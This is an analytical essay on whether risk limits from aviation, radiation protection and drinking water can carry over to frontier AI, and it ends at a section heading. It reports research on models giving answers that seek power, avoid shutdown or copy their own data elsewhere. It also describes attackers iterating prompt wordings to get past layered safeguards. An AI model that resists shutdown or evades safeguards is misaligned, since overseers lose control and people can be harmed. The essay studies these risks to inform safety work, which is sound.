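# Why risk levels from aviation, radiation protection and drinking water do not carry over directly to frontier AI catastrophe

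## What the three sectors' numbers say, and why they are compared with AI

Aviation, radiation protection and drinking-water supply each deal with some risk of death or illness that nobody knows how to remove entirely. In all three, regulators and international bodies have set a number for how much of that risk they will tolerate, and engineers, radiation physicists and water companies check their work against it. Such a number is a sector risk level. It may be a hard limit or a target, and may refer to an accident, a dose or a disease.

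Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has no internationally agreed number of this kind. Yet several people who build these systems say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and some put the probability of human extinction at 10% or more. It is natural to compare those estimates with the risk people tolerate from an aircraft or a reactor, and the comparison makes frontier AI look unacceptably dangerous. Critics of the comparison answer that the older numbers rest on counted accidents, measured doses and long experience, and that a number borrowed for AI would have no such basis.

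### Three numbers, three units

The best-known figure in aviation is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart apply it when they certify the design of a large passenger aircraft. The manufacturer must show that each "catastrophic" failure condition, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, is no more probable than that. The limit applies to each condition rather than to the whole aircraft, because regulators derived it by dividing a tolerable accident rate among roughly a hundred such conditions. For collisions between aircraft, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, uses a separate "target level of safety". In en-route airspace this is commonly 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each direction in which two aircraft can lose separation (sideways,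 lengthways and vertically). Both figures are meant chiefly to protect the people on board.

Radiation protection starts with a dose limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of scientists, recommends that no member of the public receive more than 1 millisievert a year from regulated activities such as running a nuclear plant, and most governments have put that limit into law. The sievert is a unit of absorbed radiation, weighted for how much harm each type of radiation does and how sensitive each organ is. Natural background radiation and a patient's own medical scans do not count towards the limit. Operators must also keep doses as far below the limit as is reasonable. This rule is called optimisation in radiation protection and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") in other fields.

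For drinking water, the number is a probability of disease over a lifetime. Toxicologists usually assume that no dose of a chemical that causes cancer by damaging genes is perfectly safe. For these chemicals, the World Health Organization (WHO) Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality generally set the guideline value at the concentration that would cause at most about one extra cancer among 100,000 people who drink the water for 70 years. The calculation assumes an adult who drinks two litres a day. WHO's values are not binding until a country adopts them, and countries may choose a stricter or looser level.

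These numbers can be converted into one another only with extra assumptions, and they then disagree. The ICRP's coefficient is roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. At that rate, someone who received the full 1 millisievert every year for 70 years would run a risk of about one in 300, about 350 times the WHO figure. Hardly anyone receives that much, because of optimisation, so the comparison makes radiation protection look somewhat laxer than it is in practice. Still, anyone who wants to borrow a tolerable risk level from older sectors has to say which sector they chose and why.

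### From observed harm to a limit

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, shows how a harm becomes a usable number. Doctors first observed that workers who breathed benzene developed leukaemia more often than other people. Researchers then estimated a dose-response relation, a curve that shows how the probability of harm rises with exposure. For a person who drinks two litres of water a day, WHO used the curve to find the concentration that matches one extra cancer in 100,000, about 10 micrograms per litre. A laboratory can measure the concentration in a sample of tap water, and the water company acts if it exceeds the limit. WHO can revise the value when new evidence arrives.

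The steps are to observe harm, estimate a rate or a dose-response relation, define who is exposed, measure a physical quantity, compare it with the limit, and make revisions. Aviation follows the same steps. Investigators divide the number of accidents by the hours flown to get an accident rate directly, and the measured quantities are the failure rates of parts such as pumps, sensors and actuators. Revisions follow crashes and near misses, sometimes within days.

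Each link raises a question about frontier AI:

- Has anyone counted the harms, and divided them by a sensible measure of activity?
- Do small failures teach developers and regulators what they would need to know about large ones?
- Does any measurable property of a model stand to catastrophe as micrograms of benzene stand to leukaemia?
- Who is the exposed person when one event could reach everybody?
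- What becomes of revision if the first error is also the last?

Wherever a link is missing, we also need to ask whether models and expert judgement can substitute for it, and which of the institutions around the number would still be useful without it.

The older sectors also fail some of these tests. Nobody has ever observed the one extra cancer in 100,000, because it is too small an increase to pick out among the cancers that people get anyway. The figure comes from extending a curve well below the doses at which researchers saw harm. AI passes some of the tests, since some harms it contributes to, such as fraud, are common enough to count.

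### What "catastrophe" and "threshold" mean

An AI catastrophe is a very large harm that frontier AI causes or enables. The term covers events of such different sizes that it is nearly useless unless the size is specified. Three sizes matter for the comparison: tens of deaths, roughly the toll of an airliner crash; millions of deaths; and human extinction.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has described what the first two might look like. In a conversation recounted in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, he imagined a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or stops its banks and payments for weeks. The deaths would be among people who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. An engineered pathogen could do far worse. For scale, Russell cited the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, with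 about 4,000 deaths, and COVID, with 20 million. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO, he contrasted a Chernobyl-sized disaster with a much worse one in which humans lose control of AI altogether, and put Chernobyl's indirect deaths at "maybe tens of thousands". The two Chernobyl tolls differ so much because scientists calculated most of the deaths from estimated radiation doses rather than counting them.

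Some researchers also count harms other than deaths. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) include large-scale discrimination, economic loss and damage to social norms among the risks they call intolerable. They warn that a narrow focus on spectacular misuse draws attention away from hazards that already exist. The warning is fair, but including such different harms makes it even harder to express "AI risk" as a single number.

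Individual risk is the probability that one exposed person is killed or harmed in a given period. Societal risk is the probability of events that kill many people at once, which analysts usually state as a frequency for each number of deaths. A person who lives next to a chemical plant may face the same individual risk whether ten or ten thousand others live on the street, but the plant's societal risk is much higher with ten thousand. The radiation and water numbers are limits on individual risk. The aviation number is a frequency of events per flight hour, and converting it to individual risk requires knowing how many hours a person spends in the air.

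The terms used for AI are newer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary. A risk threshold expresses that point as a probability and severity of harm, for example "less than one chance in a million a year of an event that kills a thousand people". A capability threshold expresses it as something a model can do, together with the safeguards that ability calls for. For example, a developer might decide that a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon needs strict security and strong filters before release.

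At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The large developers' published frameworks rely mainly on capabilities. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but add that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield only a very broad plausible range and no clear threshold. A 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler and colleagues nevertheless argued for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk.

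Like an AI capability threshold, the 1 millisievert radiation limit is a proxy, since it limits dose rather than cancer itself. A capability threshold therefore resembles the radiation limit more closely than it resembles aviation's 10⁻⁹, which is a probability of the harm itself. However, the ICRP has an agreed curve relating dose to cancer risk, while AI developers so far have no agreed way to relate capability to the risk of catastrophe.

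### Russell's number

Russell puts a figure on the comparison, starting from nuclear reactors. Reactor-safety targets belong to a different branch of regulation from the dose limit. They cap how often a serious accident may happen, while the dose limit caps the radiation people receive in ordinary operation. In the press interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if people accept a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, the acceptable risk of extinction must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The heads of AI companies estimate the risk of catastrophic harm to humanity at 10% to 25%. Russell concludes that present systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

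Russell has made the argument repeatedly, and the details vary. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes at length his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. There he again arrived at about one in 100 million a year, but he based the figure on asteroids, arguing that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk humanity already faces from space. Koch's column *Germansplaining*, about a talk Russell gave in Munich, reports a looser figure for reactors. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he added that engineers at leading laboratories had told him the risk was 60% or 70%.

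| Occasion | Tolerated risk of a reactor accident | Acceptable risk of extinction | Estimated risk from AI | Gap as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press interview, December 2025 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10% to 25% | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Testimony, December 2025 | none (asteroids instead) | about 1 in 100 million a year | about 25% | none |
| Talk in Munich | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100 million | about 10% | 10 million times |
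| New Delhi, February 2026 | below 1 in 10 million a year | none | 10% to 20%; 60% to 70% from some engineers | 10 to 50 million times |

The arithmetic behind Russell's argument is loose in places. A 10% risk divided by one in 100 million gives ten million, the figure used in Munich, not the 100,000 of the December interview. The two risks also cover different periods. The acceptable risk is per year, whereas "10%" in these conversations usually means the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, or happens within some decades. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year. This correction barely weakens Russell's argument, because the risk is still a million times the acceptable level.

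Russell's acceptable figure is less certain than its precision suggests. The reactor figure he starts from differs by a factor of ten between talks, and international advice has been less strict than either version. In 1999 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group gave a target for severe core damage at new plants of about one in 100,000 per plant per year, with large releases at least ten times rarer. Russell makes the limit for extinction ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. But extinction would kill about two million times as many people as Chernobyl did, on his figure of 4,000 deaths, and a rule that kept expected deaths constant would require a limit of something like one in 20 trillion a year. The reactor figure doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be. His comparison with asteroid risk has a different weakness, which is that nobody agreed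 to that risk; people put up with it because until recently they could do nothing about it. One in 100 million a year is best read as Russell's judgement of what "the human race would accept as reasonable", as he put it in his testimony, and that judgement is if anything rather lenient.

The estimate of AI risk is weaker still. In the same testimony, Russell was asked whether there is any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. He said that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, and called one widely quoted estimate of 25% a best guess. His comparison therefore divides a guess by a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI asked the court to exclude him as a witness and dismissed his views as "speculative" and "alarmist", although its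 own chief executive had signed a public warning about extinction from AI. Russell, in effect, wants the developer to supply the missing evidence. In Munich he said that a company should have to demonstrate, before it deploys a product, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. Under that rule, a poor estimate would be a reason to withhold the product, whereas OpenAI's lawyers used it as a reason to discount Russell's views.

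In September 2026 the comparison reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The same article also gives the main reason to be cautious about this comparison, which is that inside a laboratory, 10% "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". A Boeing engineer bases a failure probability on test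 records and fleet data, while Hubinger's 10% is a sincere report of how worried he is. Both are probabilities, but it is far from obvious that one can subtract or divide them as if they were the same kind of quantity.

Russell's own comparison with aircraft that month was more careful, because it didn't depend on a number. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared releasing an AI system to selling an aeroplane or a medicine, which nobody may do until the product meets safety requirements. This borrows the older sectors' procedure but leaves open what the requirements should be. At another event, covered in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which at least avoids applying the same figure to a power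 cut and an extinction.

### "Beware the analogy"

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and several non-profit groups discussed the comparison between AI and older industries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, brought them together. The OECD's short account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, covers the comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy".

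It cites the FAA's one in a billion as an example of a precise, probabilistic threshold, and reports two obstacles to setting one like it for frontier AI. The systems are by definition novel and keep changing, so data on past incidents are scarce. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to say in advance what they might do and to whom. Participants also worried that a technical-looking figure can hide the fact that somebody has already made a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. Some warned against holding every kind of AI risk to one standard of evidence, since cybercrime has a track record and autonomous AI behaviour is much newer.

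The survey by Schuett and colleagues, which the OECD helped to run in autumn 2024, suggests that this unease extends beyond the Paris meeting. It invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. One statement was that risk thresholds for AI should draw on those of other industries, and another gave as a challenge that such thresholds might not apply to AI at all. Respondents reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, but they generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. Without such methods, a regulator would be unsure whether a given model had crossed even a well-chosen limit.

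Someone in Paris objected to the warning, arguing that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. The history supports this. Calder Hall in England, the first nuclear station to supply a public grid on an industrial scale, opened in 1956. By 1967, Reginald Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority was proposing limits on how often a reactor might release radioactive material, with lower frequencies for larger releases. He had very few years of reactor operation to draw on and no long record of severe accidents. If a shortage of incident data were a decisive reason against numerical limits, it would have ruled out Farmer's proposal too.

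That addresses the first obstacle well but does little about the second. Farmer knew roughly which materials inside a reactor could hurt people, how much of them there was, and which barriers they would have to get through. There is no such inventory for a general-purpose model. The same model can write software, advise patients and answer questions about viruses, and its developers often learn what else it can do only after training it.

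## What counted accidents can prove about a rate

Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure comes from a count of accidents and some rough assumptions. No AI catastrophe has killed millions of people so far. That count of zero is still evidence, and statisticians can calculate which accident rates it rules out.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority had to decide how safe Concorde's systems should be before any supersonic airliner had carried a passenger. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show compliance, explains the reasoning. The regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10% of severe accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. For Concorde to do no worse,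 the combined probability of all its catastrophic system failures had to stay below one in ten million per flight hour.

Checking every hazard against one shared total turned out to be laborious and not very practical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

- 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together
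- 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each of them

European guidance starts from the same one per million and the same 10%, according to Sassofia (2024), a firm that trains aviation staff.

Of these figures, only the one in a million comes from counted accidents. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the FAA calls the hundred failure conditions "theoretical". If a modern airliner had 1,000 of them, each could meet the limit while the aircraft exceeded its allowance tenfold. The FAA has still kept the Concorde values, reasoning that aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. It also says they are not goals for the accident rate, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A somewhat higher figure, such as 3 × 10⁻⁹, can still pass because failure rates for components are seldom precise.

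### What airlines count today

In 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled flights by aircraft heavier than 5.7 tonnes, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, or 0.11 per million. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted fewer accidents, 51 in 38.7 million flights (1.32 per million), but more fatal ones, eight.

IATA and ICAO count different things. IATA counts a non-fatal accident only if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whereas ICAO also counts events such as a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence. But IATA includes charter, cargo and repositioning flights, which probably explains its higher number of fatal accidents. The two also report different death tolls for the year's worst crash. IATA, whose figures cover people on board, gives 241 deaths for Air India flight 171, while ICAO gives 260 for the year's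 deadliest accident, apparently because it adds the people on the ground. These differences cause few problems, because both organisations publish their definitions and apply them to every flight. Still, even in the sector with the best records in the world, the accident rate changes by a factor of 1.7 depending on the definition of an accident.

Small counts also vary by chance. ICAO reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% in a year, as the number went from ten to four. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. A longer period gives a steadier figure. According to IATA, there was an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. If a flight lasts two and a half hours, as in one of the FAA's worked examples, the recent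 figure is equivalent to one fatal accident in 14 million flight hours. That rate is far lower than the one in a million that the British regulators started from, though their "severe" accidents are not quite the same category as IATA's fatal ones.

On the same assumption, the world's airliners fly nearly 100 million hours a year. A failure condition that they all shared, with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would occur about once a decade. If it occurred twice in a year, regulators would have good reason to think that a calculation was wrong. No single manufacturer can check the number in advance, but it can eventually be checked against the record of the whole fleet.

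### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. A larger p makes a clean record less likely, and statisticians usually rule out values of p that would give it less than a 5% chance. Since e^(−np) falls to 5% when np is about 3, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. If a doctor gives a drug to 300 patients and none has a bad reaction, the true rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1%.

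Put differently, a clean record of any length leaves room for up to three events in the next stretch of the same length.

Under the rule, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and all the world's airliners together would take about 30 years.

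AI has not yet caused a catastrophe with millions of deaths. Treating that record as ten years long is generous, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Even ten years without such a catastrophe would exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. At a rate just below that bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following ten years would be about 95%. The same record would also be compatible with a risk close to zero.

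The clean record therefore does little to settle the disagreement described earlier. If the risk were 10% per decade, the figure Evan Hubinger gave as a minimum for extinction, a decade would have a 90% chance of passing without incident. If it were Stuart Russell's acceptable one in 100 million a year, the decade would almost certainly pass without incident. Someone who thought the two equally likely at the start of a clean decade should still give the higher risk a 47% chance of being correct at the end. Even this overstates how much the record shows, because Hubinger was talking about systems that nobody has built yet.

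Humanity would have to survive for about 300 million years to show by counting that its risk of extinction is below one in 100 million a year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. Airlines can collect flight hours faster by flying more aircraft, but there is only one human species to observe. Russell's reactor figure has a milder form of the same problem. Demonstrating a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year would take 30 million reactor-years without a meltdown, and the world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 in total. Since counting can't prove such a low rate for reactors either, it would be unfair to treat this as a special defect of AI risk estimates. The important question is what other evidence people can use instead.

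### Why testing before service falls short

A flight-test programme for a new airliner lasts a few thousand hours. If a system runs for 3,000 hours without failing, its makers have shown that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours, but the target rate is a million times lower.

For pumps and bearings, engineers can fill part of the gap with laboratory tests and the records of similar parts on older aircraft. This is harder for software, which doesn't wear out but fails when it meets a situation its designers got wrong, so two programs that do the same job may have entirely different faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that testers would have to run a single copy of a program for more than a million years to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour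 flight. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the test would still take over a century. They found that models that extrapolate from the pace at which programmers find and fix bugs did not solve the problem either.

The same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how confident a reasonable observer should be after watching a program run without failure. An observer who began with no strong opinion and watched for t hours should give about even odds that the program will run for another t hours without failing, and a one in eleven chance that it will run for another 10t. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours, the observer must either watch for about a billion hours or have been nearly convinced at the start. Littlewood and Strigini considered what might justify such prior confidence, including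 mathematical proofs, good programming practice and the record of earlier products. They judged all of these worth having, but none strong enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

On this reasoning, a person with no prior opinion who has seen ten years without an AI catastrophe should expect a 50% chance of another ten without one. But almost everyone in the debate has a prior opinion, and a ten-year record is too short to bring those opinions into agreement.

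The FAA says in its circular that exhaustive tests of complex, integrated systems may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states the systems might enter. It therefore lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing the work and verifying the result. The process is more rigorous when the possible consequences are more serious. It makes errors less likely but does not give a failure probability for the code.

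The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its numerical probability rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers numerical estimates of pilot error infeasible at present. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ therefore applies to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" hazards, not to everything that can bring down an aircraft. General-purpose AI seems much closer to the evacuation case than to a statistically controllable hazard such as hydraulic pump failure, because its list of uses and users is open-ended.

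Airliners nevertheless turn out to be about as safe as their makers predict. The sociologist John Downer attributes this largely to slow changes in design and long experience of crashes.

### How redundancy multiplies, and what breaks the multiplication

On paper, manufacturers get from thousands of hours to billions by multiplying. Suppose a hydraulic system fails once in 1,000 flight hours, a rate that 3,000 clean hours of testing can support. Give the aircraft three such systems, any one of which is enough to fly it. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is then

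10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

About 9,000 hours of testing have replaced 3 billion. This is one reason American and European rules require that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, as well as that a catastrophe be extremely improbable.

The multiplication is correct only if the three failures are independent. Suppose one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other two systems. The chance of losing all three is then about 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 10,000 times the target. A fourth system would not help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

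Such causes have occurred in commercial aviation. In 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar and left the oil seals off each one. All three engines lost their oil on the way from Miami to the Bahamas, and the crew got back only because they restarted one. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City.

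The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks manufacturers to study it separately. They have to look at equipment that sits close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several units at once. Some aircraft depend on their flight controls to suppress flutter, a violent vibration of the wings or tail. For these aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its *CS-25 Amendment 24* guidance that a double hydraulic or double electrical failure does not normally count as extremely improbable "regardless of probability calculations".

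In one of its worked examples, the FAA similarly declines to rely on a product of small probabilities alone. The example combines an active failure, with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a flight of two and a half hours, and a hidden failure that mechanics would find only at a check every 1,000 hours. The chance that the hidden failure is already present is 4 in 1,000. The product is 10⁻⁹ for the whole flight, which is within the hourly limit, but the FAA marks the combination as non-compliant. Its rules cap the probability of the hidden failure at 1 in 1,000 to limit the time an aircraft spends one failure away from catastrophe.

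Engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams for the same task would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without consulting each other, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, yet two or more of them failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs were hard to handle, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli showed that when failure rates are very low, confirming that redundant programs fail independently would take about as much data as measuring the whole system directly, so testers cannot avoid that work by assuming independence.

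AI developers also use safeguards in layers. A company might train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, screen requests with a filter, and have a second model check the answers. If each layer missed one dangerous exchange in 1,000, all three would miss the same exchange only once in a billion, provided their failures were independent. An attacker can make them fail together by trying thousands of wordings, keeping those that get past the first layer, and modifying them until one gets past all three. The attacker's search is then a common cause of failure, but unlike a bird strike or a burst tyre, it is deliberate. Using the same model as the basis for both a system and its checker creates another common cause, because both may misread the same sentence. The layers are still worth having, as the three hydraulic systems were. But to learn how well they work together, developers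 have to test them together, and the 3/n limit applies to those tests too.

### Whether billions of requests can fill the gap

Airlines make under 40 million flights a year, while people send language models billions of requests a day, so AI developers seem able to measure much rarer failures than any aircraft manufacturer can. A billion requests without a failure would rule out failure rates above three in a billion per request, which looks similar to aviation's figure.

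The argument is sound for common failures that are easy to recognise. A developer who wants to know how often a model invents a legal citation, or agrees to write a fraudulent email, can collect enough cases in a day to estimate the rate well. The argument is harder to apply to events so harmful that even one a year would be too many. At a billion requests a day, a bound of three failures per billion requests still allows an average of three a day. Ten years of steady use without a failure would contain a few trillion requests. The bound per request would then be tiny, but the bound per year would still be 0.3, so counting requests instead of years does not lower it.

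Growth in use makes a clean record less reassuring. If use doubles every year, next year will see roughly as many requests as all previous years combined. If each request also carries the same small risk, a record with no catastrophes so far would still be consistent with up to three next year.

A recorded count of zero may also have missed some events. An airliner crash is hard to overlook, but nobody reads a billion AI answers, and an automatic filter might miss one that gave a competent stranger the missing step in making a pathogen.

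A more promising approach is to measure more about each request than whether it went wrong. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. An ordinary test would almost certainly record that query as safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful answer. They call this its "elicitation probability", which is one in 10,000 in this example. They estimate it for every query in a small sample and look at the highest values, because most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries.

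They then extrapolate. Each elicitation probability p is converted to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S is that share, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest scores in the sample. To predict the worst query among n, they extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-10,000-years flood from about a century of water levels.

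Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast's straight line implies that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 100 queries, with one answer to each, would almost certainly not have elicited the behavior.

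To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating and judging many answers. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the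 new method.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The researchers used samples of 1,000 queries to predict this chance for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, and their predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

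In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues tested how a model behaves when no one is trying to misuse it. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions under these instructions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

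Errors of this size would be alarming in an aircraft certification, but they are a large improvement on a test that reports zero. The method suits harms that a single answer can cause or start and that a program can recognise in the text. Dangerous instructions fit that description, and abusive messages or help with a scam probably would too. The method is much less useful for a plan that an AI agent carries out over thousands of steps, or for a kind of harm that nobody has thought to look for. A forecast that one answer in a million will contain dangerous instructions also does not predict how many people will die, which depends on who receives the answer and what that person can do with it.

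The experiments also stopped well short of the scale of real use. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the samples, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale with only slightly more extrapolation. But on a logarithmic scale, going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice the longest extrapolation they tested, and the line is fitted to ten points.

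A more serious limitation is that the sample and the later queries came from the same source. The method assumes that future users will ask the sort of thing earlier users asked, only more often. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings as it becomes more capable. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment to keep the sample current. This would help with gradual change but not with a new attack that works the first time somebody tries it.

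Aircraft makers also assume that the future will resemble the past, but they have to defend the assumption. The FAA lets a manufacturer use an older system's service record in place of a full numerical analysis only if the manufacturer can show that the new system is highly similar in both its design and how operators will use it. An AI developer relying on last year's queries in the same way would have to show that neither the model nor its uses had changed in any respect that matters. Developers could rarely show this, because they release new models largely so that people can do new things with them.

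## How sectors learn from failures, and what AI incidents can teach

Tests and redundancy calculations should not be enough to show in advance that an airliner's systems will fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators make that claim anyway, and they usually turn out to be right once the aircraft have flown long enough to check. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) tries to explain why, and why this success does not reassure us about nuclear reactors. His explanation is worth trying on frontier AI because it depends on things outsiders can investigate: how long a design stays in use, how much changes between versions, and what people do after something goes wrong.

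### Why the predictions ought to fail

Engineers can measure a part's strength or mass directly. Reliability is harder to measure because it is the absence of failure over some period, in whatever conditions arise, and a regulator has to put a number on it before the period starts. A test is informative only if it resembles real service in the ways that matter, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. Downer gives the example of bird-strike tests, in which engineers run an engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and they still disagree about the right species, number and speed.

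In most engineering, small mismatches between test and reality do little harm, but they invalidate a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours. If the testers overlook a dangerous condition that comes up once in ten million hours, the claim is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Designers look for flaws with the same tests, so on this reasoning new airliners should also fail more often than their makers calculate.

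In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) calls a failure an "epistemic accident" when it follows from a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. In 1988 a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels so that any tear would stop at the edge of one. It had also put a test section through 150,000 pressurisation cycles, twice the aircraft's design life, without a major crack. But the test section was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had badly bonded joints and had spent years in warm, salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one too long for the panels to stop.

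Downer expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. He also expects them to recur until somebody finds the cause, because every aircraft of the same design contains the same mistake.

### What regulators rely on instead

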